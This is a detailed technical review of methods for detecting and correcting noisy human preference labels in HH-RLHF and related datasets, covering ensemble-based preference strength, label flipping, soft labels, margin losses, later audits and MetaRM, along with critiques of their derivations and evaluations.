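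To check the measure, the team had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which the ten models had not trained on. The team sorted the pairs by preference strength, divided them into groups of 500, and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label in each group.

| Validation pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the human label |
|---|---|
| 500 with the lowest preference strength | 16.4% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
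| 500 with the highest preference strength | 95.6% |

The trend is strong and supports treating the lowest-scoring labels as suspect. But the validation set had about 17,000 pairs, so the lowest 500 are only about 3% of it, while a quarter of the pairs had negative averages. GPT-4 agreed with the labels about half the time on pairs with averages closer to zero. If agreement rises evenly between these points, GPT-4 would agree with the human label on roughly a third of all the negative pairs.

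GPT-4's judgment also differs from human judgment. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators 91% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (93%). But those figures come from comparing responses by trained chat models, and the annotators' high agreement suggests that these comparisons were much easier than the ones in HH-RLHF. Yeh and colleagues note that when two responses differ only subtly, GPT-4 can pick each one about half the time if asked repeatedly. The 54.4% agreement near zero could therefore reflect randomness in GPT-4 as well as in the labels.

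Shared biases could also raise the agreement. GPT-4 and ordinary reward models both tend to favour long answers, so if a worker picked a short, correct answer over a padded one, the gap could be very negative and GPT-4's label could differ from the worker's. The team told GPT-4 to ignore length when comparing chat models, but this may not remove the bias.

### Training on a tenth of the data at a time

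The team also tested how useful pairs of different preference strength are for training. It divided the training data into ten equal parts by strength, trained a new reward model on each part alone and measured each model's accuracy on the validation set.

| Part of the training data | Accuracy on validation pairs |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| 20% to 40% | About 50% |
| 40% to 90% | Clearly better than guessing |
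| Highest 10% | Good, but not the best |

The strongest tenth may be less useful because its pairs are too easy. Training loss on it fell quickly to zero, and the team thinks the models learned surface patterns. For example, a model trained on many pairs like the one about the singer's address could learn that "No" beats "Yes" without learning when a refusal is appropriate.

In a related experiment, the team started with the weakest pairs and gradually added stronger ones. They needed a large amount of good data to outweigh the harm from the weakest pairs. When they started with the strongest pairs instead, validation accuracy didn't decline during training as long as the data contained no suspect labels.

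Correct labels can also produce accuracy below 50%, so a score that low doesn't prove that the labels with the lowest gaps are wrong. In a dataset where 70% of people prefer detailed answers, 30% prefer brief ones, and everybody reports their taste accurately, reward models trained on all the data would learn to favour detail. The pairs from people who prefer brevity would then get negative gaps. A new model trained only on those pairs would learn to favour brevity and get about 30% on the validation set. Sorting by the gap would group all the minority choices together, just as it would group labelling mistakes.

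HH-RLHF contains a real example of this. Anthropic found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Annotators applied a different standard in each set, so this low accuracy doesn't mean that either set's labels are wrong. Models trained on both sets could largely learn which standard applied, but the conflict may still explain some of the pairs with negative gaps.

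### Ten models with the same bias

Averaging helps only with errors that differ between the models. If each gap is the sum of the true difference, a bias common to all ten models and an error specific to one,

$$d_{i,m} = t_i + b_i + e_{i,m},$$

then averaging ten models cuts the variance of the independent errors $e_{i,m}$ to a tenth and leaves $b_i$ untouched. The Fudan models had the same base model, architecture and data, so their common bias could be large. A small standard deviation shows only that the order of the training data made little difference.

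In the first report's kleicha example, the reward model preferred a confident falsehood to a request for details. If all ten models had this bias, the method would flag a correct label as an error. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model had a similar weakness. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time scoring a sophisticated but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

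Using more varied models should help find wrong labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared ways of cleaning preference data, including the Fudan measure, which they reproduced with eight models trained on the target dataset, and a majority vote among six public reward models. On all four datasets they tested, including HH-RLHF, removing the pairs whose labels the six models voted against produced chat models that scored higher on a separate reward model. The six models were also among the best on a public leaderboard, so their quality may have mattered as much as their variety.

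Even this vote flagged many pairs for reasons other than a wrong label. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, and found that some of the labels were correct and many of the prompts were poor, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both responses to such prompts tend to be generic or invented. Yeh and Li point out that without a set of verified labels, nobody can measure how often these methods raise false alarms.

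### Can reward gaps find divided opinions?

One might expect the team's "ambiguous" category to catch pairs on which people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets where several people had judged each pair. Opinions diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and found that individual taste or an unclear prompt had influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Preferences about the amount of detail were a factor in about 40%. Factual and other errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

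They then checked whether a small reward gap identifies pairs that people disagreed on. This method did slightly worse than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49 for every standard reward model they tested. The models often gave one response a clearly higher score even when people were split. These were single models rather than averages of ten, but averaging wouldn't fix an error that all the models share. A model that predicts the whole spread of human ratings for each response did better, with an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

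A language model acting as judge had the same problem. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs with high agreement. GPT-4's agreement with the Fudan scores is therefore weak evidence against a real difference of opinion among annotators.

A reward model has to give each response one score, so a developer might reasonably follow the majority when annotators disagree. But reversing a minority label for that reason is a decision about whose preferences should count. Wang and colleagues instead assume that human choices are noisy signs of an underlying truth, so every lasting disagreement counts as an error.

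### Later audits of HH-RLHF

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) estimated the number of faulty labels without training reward models. For each comparison, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts and showed them one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter language model as solved examples. They flagged the comparison if these examples raised or lowered the model's confidence in that comparison's label unusually strongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked the flagged comparison against the one of the 15 that contradicted it most and decided whether either was mislabelled.

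| Share of pairs that Gemini found at fault | Random pairs | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Test data | 18.4% | 31.5% |

The random pairs give a rough error rate of 15% to 18% for the whole dataset, well below the Fudan team's 25%. Song and colleagues also trained a model on the full data with DPO. The model favoured the human choice in only 41% of the comparisons that Gemini had found at fault, compared with 71% of the clean ones. This supports the Fudan team's observation that a model can train on a label and still give a higher score to the response the label marks as worse.

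Their results also show that disagreement can overstate the share of wrong labels. Three recent language models disagreed with about 37% of the human labels in the test data, around twice the share that Gemini marked as wrong in the random sample.

But Gemini's verdicts are uncertain as well. When Song and colleagues also ran the test pairs through Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. Both of the other models agreed with Gemini on just 38 of the 191 labels that it had judged wrong, mainly because the three had different thresholds for calling a label wrong.

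New human labels wouldn't settle every case either. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a 2024 audit of HH-RLHF, had annotators sort 400 items a second time into categories such as harmful, unhelpful and acceptable. The size of each category hardly changed, but agreement on individual items was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The audit relates this to the subjectivity of harm.

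Some later work nonetheless treats a reward model's scores as ground truth. *RLTHF* (2025), which proposes a way to send human annotators the most difficult pairs, cites the second report and reverses the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that its reward model scores negatively. It then uses the altered labels as the correct answers in all its experiments. Since the method also relies on a reward model to choose which pairs people should label, the experiments could count errors that the two models share as correct.

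## Does correcting the labels give better reward models and chat models?

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training a reward model on doubtful preference pairs: reversing the label, softening it, and requiring a score gap that depends on preference strength. GPT-4 clearly preferred the chat models trained by PPO with reward models that used reversed or softened labels when the prompts were harmful. The gains on ordinary requests were small enough to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the reward models themselves improved, because that depends on whose labels are treated as correct.

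The group later published this work as a conference paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which gives exact win counts that the second report shows only in charts.

### Three changes to the loss

Let $d$ be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The ordinary loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$.

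Label flipping swaps the two responses, so $d$ becomes $-d$. For the pair about studying for a test, whose average gap is −5.86, flipping cuts the loss from about 5.86 to 0.003.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair affects the reward model's training. For the study pair, the size of the slope is 0.997 with the original label, close to the maximum of 1, and only 0.003 after the flip. But these numbers apply to a reward model that has already learned to prefer the response that the original label marks as worse. A new reward model starts with gaps near zero, where the size of the slope is about 0.5 with either label, but the two labels change the gap in opposite directions. So the flip has its largest effect early in training.

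Flipping labels is also riskier than deleting the pairs. If 75% of the labels in a group of 15,000 pairs are wrong, flipping them all corrects 11,250 labels and makes 3,750 correct labels wrong. If only 40% are wrong, flipping introduces more errors than it fixes. Deleting the group would also remove more correct labels than wrong ones, but it would add no new errors.

Soft labels, also called label smoothing, treat the human choice as probable instead of certain. With a smoothing parameter $\alpha$, the loss is

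$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\sigma(-d).$$

An ordinary label always rewards a larger gap. This loss is lowest at a finite one,

$$d^* = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

which is about 2.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$. That keeps the reward model from becoming too confident, but it still favours the recorded label. On the study pair, $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces the pull in the wrong direction only from 0.997 to 0.897. To reverse the preference, $\alpha$ has to be larger than 0.5.

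The adaptive margin asks for a larger gap when the preference is stronger. If $\hat\mu$ is the pair's preference strength, the working form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-\hat\mu).$$

In the conference paper, the team also combined soft labels and the margin in a single loss. It gives the recorded choice a weight of $w = \sigma(\hat\mu)$, so the weight differs from pair to pair:

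$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strength}} = -w\log\sigma(d) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The table shows how hard each loss pulls on a new reward model, whose gaps are still zero. Positive numbers favour the recorded choice.

| | Tips for studying (strength −5.86) | Running routine (0.0027) | Singer's address (9.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Label flipped if strength is negative | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
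| Soft label, α = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.003 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Soft label based on strength | −0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The strength-based soft label sensibly reverses the first pair, nearly ignores the second and keeps the third. Its loss is lowest when $d = \hat\mu$, so it trains the new reward model to reproduce the average gap of the ten old ones. If an annotator's choice were swapped while the ten models' scores stayed the same, both $d$ and $\hat\mu$ would change sign and the loss would be unchanged. The human label therefore affects the new model only through its influence on the ten old ones. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of others, and it passes on any bias that the ten models share.

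### The misplaced margin

Equation 6 of the second report puts the margin outside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(d) - \hat\mu\big].$$

The printed formula can't work as intended. The preference strength is a fixed number for each pair, so the formula adds a constant to the loss and leaves its slope unchanged. Training would go exactly as it does without a margin. The conference paper repeats the formula and explains that larger margins produce larger losses. They do, but the increase has no effect on training because changing the reward model can't reduce it.

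The error is probably only in the formula, because the margin-only reward models trained differently from the baseline. The team cites Llama 2 as its precedent, where Meta subtracted the margin inside the sigmoid. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, says users can turn on the Llama 2 margin by adding a column to their dataset.

Meta's margins were never negative because they were based on annotators' ratings of how much better a response was, but the Fudan margins come from reward models and can be negative. If the code uses the negative values, they weaken wrong labels without correcting them. The study pair, for example, has almost no effect at the start of training, but its effect grows as the reward model learns from other pairs to score the chosen response lower. When the chosen response scores 5.86 below the rejected one, the pull towards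 the recorded label is 0.5, about half of what it would be without the margin.

### What helped on which pairs

Wang and colleagues first tested these methods on separate parts of the training data. On the two tenths of the data with the lowest preference strength, where reward models had done worse than guessing, flipping the labels raised accuracy to about the level reached on normal data. The team took this as further confirmation that the original labels were wrong.

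But this result follows almost automatically from the earlier one. Flipping every label in a training set is equivalent to reversing the sign of every score, so a reward model that would have been right 35% of the time should now be right about 65% of the time. Accuracy would also rise this way if the original labels recorded a real minority taste rather than mistakes.

On the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly, since the gaps were already large. Soft labels kept the training loss from falling to zero too quickly. Combining them with the margin worked best, both here and on the lowest tenth after its labels were flipped. On pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles, which are close to ties, the margin helped a little and soft labels hardly helped.

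The conference paper reports a smoothing value of $\alpha = 0.8$ for the strongest tenth, which by its own definition would train the reward model against the clearest preferences. The 0.8 is more likely the weight on the recorded choice, as in the paper's later formula. The values of 0.05 and 0.2 for the lowest tenth would then be softened flips rather than mild smoothing. The difference matters to anyone copying the method, because the paper credits both smoothing and flipping with preventing overfitting on that tenth.

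The team also tried standard methods for learning from noisy labels, but found them poorly suited to preferences. Those methods typically assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but people are more likely to choose the worse response when the two are close in quality. The report gives no results for these methods.

### Three validation sets, two winners

For the main comparison, the team trained reward models on the full dataset in five ways: the ordinary loss, flipped labels, the margin, flipping plus the margin, and soft labels plus the margin. In the conference paper, flipping applied to the lowest 10% of pairs. The team measured accuracy on three validation sets:

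- the held-out pairs with their original human labels;
- the same pairs with labels from GPT-4;
- only the pairs on which the human and GPT-4 labels agree.

On the original labels, the ordinary and margin-only reward models reached the highest accuracy, which peaked near step 4,500 and then declined. On the other two sets they lost this advantage, and the methods that corrected or softened labels were steadier and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary reward model had fitted noise.

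Which reward model scores best depends on the validation set because the first two sets differ only in their labels for the disputed pairs. On each disputed pair, a reward model that agrees with the human label disagrees with GPT-4's, so it is right on one set and wrong on the other. There seem to be many of these pairs. The published accuracy curves lie at roughly 66% to 71% on the first two sets and 78% to 82% on the third. If a reward model scores 70%, 69% and 80% on the three sets, the human and GPT-4 labels must agree on only about 65% of the pairs.

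The ordinary model's lead is also hard to explain as fitted noise, because random mistakes in the training labels can't help predict random mistakes in held-out labels. To do better on the original validation set, a reward model has to learn something regular about how the annotators choose. This could be a careless habit or a real preference that GPT-4's choices don't reflect, such as a liking for short answers.

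The way the team split the data may also have helped the ordinary model. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*, the team mixed HH-RLHF together and divided it again into training and validation pairs. Anthropic's workers chose between responses at each turn of a conversation, so the new training and validation sets may both contain choices by the same worker in the same conversation.

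The decline in accuracy after the peak is better evidence of overfitting. In the conference paper, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell on all three sets, so the result doesn't depend on whose labels are right. The margin-only model declined less, which is consistent with the margin reducing the influence of wrong labels without eliminating it.

The timing of the decline, however, suggests that stopping after one epoch would avoid most of it without any label correction. With 151,000 training pairs and a batch size of 32, one epoch takes about 4,700 steps, so the peak comes near the end of the first epoch. The decline begins when the reward model is trained on the same pairs again and can start to memorize them. The second report's experimental details specify one epoch of reward-model training, so the reward models used in PPO were probably close to their peaks.

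Label flipping also made the reward models more confident. With flipping, most predicted probabilities were near 0 or 1 after about 5,000 steps, compared with 10,000 without it. The team sees this as faster learning of people's true intent. But if annotators often disagree, a good reward model should assign intermediate probabilities to many pairs. Flipping removes the labels that contradict the majority pattern, which makes the data easier to fit whether or not those labels were mistakes.

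### GPT-4's comparisons after PPO

The chat models are a more useful test, since a reward model exists to train them. GPT-4-turbo compared each one with a chat model trained by PPO on an ordinary reward model. Each cell shows wins, ties and losses on 100 prompts:

| Reward model used in PPO | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries | Summaries in a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 | 49 / 15 / 36 |
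| Flipped labels | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 | 53 / 12 / 35 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 | 52 / 14 / 34 |
| Soft labels based on strength | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

The harmful prompts came from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke bad answers. On these prompts, the margin alone led by only 16 points, while the other methods, which corrected or softened labels, led by 53 to 62. The conference paper accordingly credits three methods with a significant improvement, while the second report had credited all four.

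On helpful prompts, the best result is a lead of 12 points. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Flipping labels alone and using the margin alone each produced as many losses as wins.

For summaries the pattern reversed. The margin did well, while flipping alone led by 11 points with a standard error of nearly 10. The team attributes this to the summarization dataset, which OpenAI collected and which has less noise for flipping to correct. This is plausible, and it suggests developers should check how noisy their data is before reversing any labels.

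The team suspects that labels on harmful prompts were especially noisy. It also says that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, which could explain the smaller gain on helpful prompts.

A published example suggests another reason for the large gain. A homeless user said they wanted to live in a Walmart. The SFT model explained how to hide in the store. The ordinary PPO model said it couldn't provide any information. The model trained with soft labels and the margin advised against staying there without permission and suggested local organizations that help people find shelter. GPT-4 was instructed to consider helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it could easily prefer the third answer to the second even though both are harmless. If this example is typical, the new reward models taught the chat model to refuse more helpfully rather than more often.

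Another example is less convincing. Asked whether it is legal to put nails into a bat in Florida, the SFT model answered that making weapons for self-defence is generally legal unless a law prohibits it. The new model answered that making or using such a weapon is generally not legal. The ordinary PPO model declined to give legal advice. The team presents the new model's answer as the most helpful, but it contradicts the SFT model's answer, and neither cites a law.

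### Were the better models just longer?

The conference paper adds two tests with more difficult questions, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard column gives the win rate against the ordinary PPO model:

| Reward model used in PPO | MT-Bench score | Arena-Hard win rate | Average tokens on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.82 | 50.0% | 338 |
| Margin | 6.11 | 53.8% | 356 |
| Flipped labels | 6.22 | 55.2% | 364 |
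| Flipped labels and margin | 6.27 | 52.0% | 366 |
| Soft labels based on strength | 6.32 | 55.3% | 386 |

All the new models scored higher and wrote longer answers. The model with the longest answers also had the highest score on both tests. Length can't explain all of the improvement, because flipping labels with and without the margin led to answers of almost the same length but different win rates. Still, a comparison at equal length would probably show smaller gains.

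The ordinary PPO model may also have been a weak baseline. In the second report, these PPO runs had no KL penalty, and training with the ordinary reward model became erratic near the end. Adding a KL penalty might have given the ordinary model much of the same benefit. The team didn't compare the reward models with the penalty in place, which is how most developers would use them.

### How much random error a reward model can tolerate

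In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the results. They report that the models' accuracy was largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped.

A short calculation shows why random errors do so little damage. If people choose one response with probability $P$ and a share $p$ of labels is then flipped, the recorded share becomes

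$$P' = p + (1-2p)P.$$

When 30% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference for one response becomes a 66% preference. The same response is still preferred, so a reward model with enough data ranks the pair correctly, but the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. Shen and colleagues likewise observed that with more flipped labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing.

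The reward models even became better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped to add errors. The added errors counteracted the original models' overconfidence. Flipping suspicious labels to correct them raises confidence instead, so the Fudan team's corrected reward models may have needed recalibration.

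Random errors still do harm, though. With 30% of labels flipped, a reward model needs roughly six times as many pairs to estimate a small preference equally well. Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, the combination the Fudan team used, also did much worse than the general conclusion suggests, keeping 78.9% of its original accuracy, the lowest figure for any model and dataset. If the original accuracy was about 70%, that leaves 55%, barely above guessing. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7%.

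HH-RLHF may have been sensitive because many of its labels were already wrong. If 20% were wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would raise the share to 38%. Shen and colleagues also suspect its original labels were noisier, since confidence fell faster on HH-RLHF than on some other datasets.

Random flipping doesn't test errors that follow a pattern, such as a regular preference for confident falsehoods. These errors are more dangerous because training the reward model on more data only reinforces them.

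### Repeating the correction elsewhere

The clearest repetition of label flipping comes from *RLTHF*, whose researchers flipped 20% of the labels in OpenAI's summarization data as well as a quarter of those in HH-RLHF. To test the effect, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with the SFT model's on 4,000 test prompts per dataset:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on summaries |
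|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped where the gap was negative | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, but the gain on summaries could be. Flipping also helped less on summaries in the Fudan results. The test is valuable because it used a different base model, training algorithm and judge. The researchers conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. Flipping could also have helped by making the labels more consistent, even where the original choice was defensible.

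In the same study, the researchers also trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o and targeted human corrections, using the flipped labels as the human answers. They then used this reward model to relabel all of HH-RLHF. A model trained with DPO on the new labels won 58.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, more than one trained with DPO on the flipped human labels. A reward model's consistent judgments can apparently be better training data than the labels it learned from, much as with the Fudan team's strength-based soft labels.

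Other teams discard doubtful pairs instead of flipping their labels. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training reward models on a mixture of public datasets, excludes pairs with small score differences because their preferences tend to be noisy. It can do this only for datasets that include absolute scores. HH-RLHF has no such scores, and about 115,000 of its pairs stayed in the mixture. Yeh and Li also removed suspect pairs. Removing a pair whose label is reversed loses information that flipping would recover, but it never turns a correct label into a wrong one.

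The more recent *CleanRM* (2026) trains reward models on noisy feedback together with a few clean examples. Its clean labels are existing ratings converted into yes-or-no feedback, and for UltraFeedback those ratings come from GPT-4. This makes controlled experiments possible, but "clean" means only that a label agrees with the original rating. The Fudan team's GPT-4 validation set has the same limitation.

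Developers who want to try the Fudan method on HH-RLHF don't have to train ten reward models, because the released dataset contains each model's scores for both responses, along with the average gap and its standard deviation. The chosen and rejected responses are still in their original order, even though the dataset's name includes the word "cleaned". Only the validation pairs have GPT-4 labels. Users have to decide which labels to flip, soften or drop. With any other dataset, they would first have to train the ensemble themselves, and the team lists this expense as a limitation.

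### Does a better reward model give a better chat model?

Even a real improvement in a reward model may not improve the chat model trained with it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested this with four reward models, which had either 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture that added several other datasets. The researchers evaluated each reward model directly with RewardBench and a best-of-16 test. RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the right response in a varied set of test pairs. In the best-of-16 test, the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one.

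They then used each reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model with PPO. The last two columns show the results, with the SFT model at 46.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 56.8 on average across all tests:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
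| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the chat model with the lowest average score. The reward model that did best in the best-of-16 test also produced the best chat model, but a gain nearly twice as large in that test led to a difference of only 0.6 points after PPO. Mathematics was the main exception, and only for the larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

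For the Fudan results, this means that a difference of a few points in validation accuracy is weak evidence of how the chat model will perform, whichever labels are used to measure accuracy. The Fudan reward models were also within about five points of one another in accuracy, yet their chat models behaved very differently on harmful prompts. An average over many tests could easily hide such a specific change.

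The same study gives more support to improving the preference data. When its researchers ran PPO with five datasets, average scores ranged from 55.9 to 62.2, a much wider spread than among the four reward models. The datasets also differed in their prompts and responses, so better labels can't explain the whole spread. For a closer comparison, the researchers used DPO with preferences built from UltraFeedback in two ways. Averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for GPT-4's single overall score.

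That gain came from asking raters more precise questions, not from correcting their answers afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists related ways to get better human labels, including selecting annotators, giving them more detailed rules and designing easier interfaces.

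## Can a reward model keep working as the chat model changes?

As PPO changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike the ones it learned from, and correcting its labels doesn't change that. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to handle this distribution shift. Contrastive learning gave modest gains. With MetaRM, a method that retrains the reward model between rounds of PPO without new human labels, the chat models improved a lot over three or four rounds. But the team didn't run the same number of rounds without MetaRM, so much of the gain may come from the extra rounds.

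### Scores that bunch together

The same group described MetaRM separately in a preprint, *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and a conference paper, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025). To show the problem, they had the policy write two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the gap between their reward scores. The gaps shrank during PPO, and most were close to zero by the end. They concluded that the reward model could no longer tell the responses apart.

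There is another explanation, which is that the responses had become more alike. PPO makes a policy more certain of what to write, and two nearly identical answers should get nearly identical scores. The conference paper's own measurements point this way. On a scale where higher means more similar, responses to the harmlessness test went from 0.07 for the SFT model to 0.47 after ordinary PPO. (This covers the whole test set rather than repeated answers to one prompt, so it isn't conclusive.)

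Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give cleaner evidence that unfamiliar responses are a problem. They trained five reward models on preference pairs for the same prompts. The pairs came either from the 2.8-billion-parameter policy they were about to train or from UltraFeedback. A larger reward model labeled all the pairs and served as the ground truth.

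| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 58.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 76.2% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| Variance of scores for the policy's responses | 0.314 | 0.438 | 0.555 | 0.616 | 0.630 |

Training on the policy's own responses made the reward model more accurate on them and more decisive. Training on an even mixture of these and the other responses produced most of the improvement and barely reduced accuracy on the others.

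*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of SFT responses generally won't produce the best reward model for a later policy. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly fits them best where its training data is densest. The argument doesn't apply to a reward model flexible enough to match human preferences everywhere, which would eventually learn them from SFT responses alone because a language model gives every possible response some probability.

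In Fudan's HH-RLHF experiments, the dataset and the policy were mismatched from the beginning. Anthropic's models wrote the dataset's responses, while the policy started from a Llama 2 model that the team had fine-tuned on other conversations.

### Contrastive learning

Wang and colleagues first used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the vectors that the reward model computes for whole responses. The vectors for chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the preference loss only compares answers to the same prompt, and the chosen answer to one prompt may be worse than the rejected answer to another.

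Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to two versions of one input and different vectors to different inputs. The team made the two versions by running the same text through the reward model twice with 5% dropout. It tried two losses. With SimCSE, originally a method for sentence embeddings, the loss for input $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j')/\tau}},$$

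where $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the two vectors for that input, $j$ runs over the batch, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how much the closest competitors count. SwAV, which comes from computer vision, instead assigns each vector to clusters around a set of learned prototypes, and the network has to predict one version's assignment from the other version. In both cases the team added the contrastive loss to the ordinary preference loss with an adjustable weight.

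The team also had to choose whether to contrast the vectors of single responses or the differences between the chosen and rejected vectors in each pair. SimCSE on single responses did best overall, although differences seem the more natural choice because the score is a linear function of the vector, so the difference determines the score gap. The reason may be that a reward model needs all these differences to point in roughly the same direction, towards the human choice, while a contrastive loss pushes the differences from separate pairs apart.

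PPO without a KL penalty gave steadier rewards with the contrastive reward models, and the resulting chat models were slightly better. Batch size could explain part of this, since it was 16 for the contrastive reward models and 32 for the others. The smaller batch allows twice as many updates per epoch. The contrastive losses also separate a chosen response from a rejected one just as they would any two texts, so they contain no information about preferences.

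### MetaRM step by step

Meta-learning usually means training a model so that it does well after a further step of adaptation. In MetaRM, that further step spreads out the scores of the policy's latest responses. One update of the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts for which the latest policy has written five responses each. In the first round, the SFT model writes them. Nobody labels these responses.
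2. Score them and compute how far apart the scores for each prompt are.
3. Take a gradient step that increases this spread, which gives temporary parameters $\theta'$.
4. Compute the ordinary preference loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a batch of the original human comparisons, using $\theta'$.
5. Apply the resulting gradient to the original parameters $\theta$ and discard $\theta'$.

With $k$ responses and $r_i$ as the score of response $i$, the spread is

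$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_i-r_j|\big),$$

and the two updates are

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta').$$

Both step sizes, $\eta$ and $\alpha$, were 5 × 10⁻⁶. After one pass through the human comparisons, the new reward model guides another round of PPO, and the resulting policy generates the responses for the next round.

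The function $\sigma$ is steepest at zero, so the spreading step has its strongest effect on near ties. The step doesn't use any information about which response is better. If two answers score 1.0 and 1.2, it widens the gap in favour of the second, even if that answer is made up and only reads more fluently. The only information about quality comes from the human comparisons in step 4, which have not changed.

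### What the derivation leaves out

Wang and colleagues explain MetaRM with an approximation. For a small $\eta$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta).$$

The added term is a dot product, which measures how much two gradients point the same way. The team interprets this to mean that the reward model learns more from human comparisons that also help it spread out the new scores, and less from other comparisons.

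The derivation has two problems. To reach its conclusion, the team treats the factor $(1+\eta\nabla^2\mathcal{J})^{-1}$ as a constant because it is fixed for a given batch. But it is a matrix, so it can turn the gradient as well as rescale it, and its effect is of the same order in $\eta$ as the dot product itself. Dropping one while keeping the other isn't justified. The gradient that the algorithm really uses is approximately

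$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta') \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\theta)\,\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta).$$

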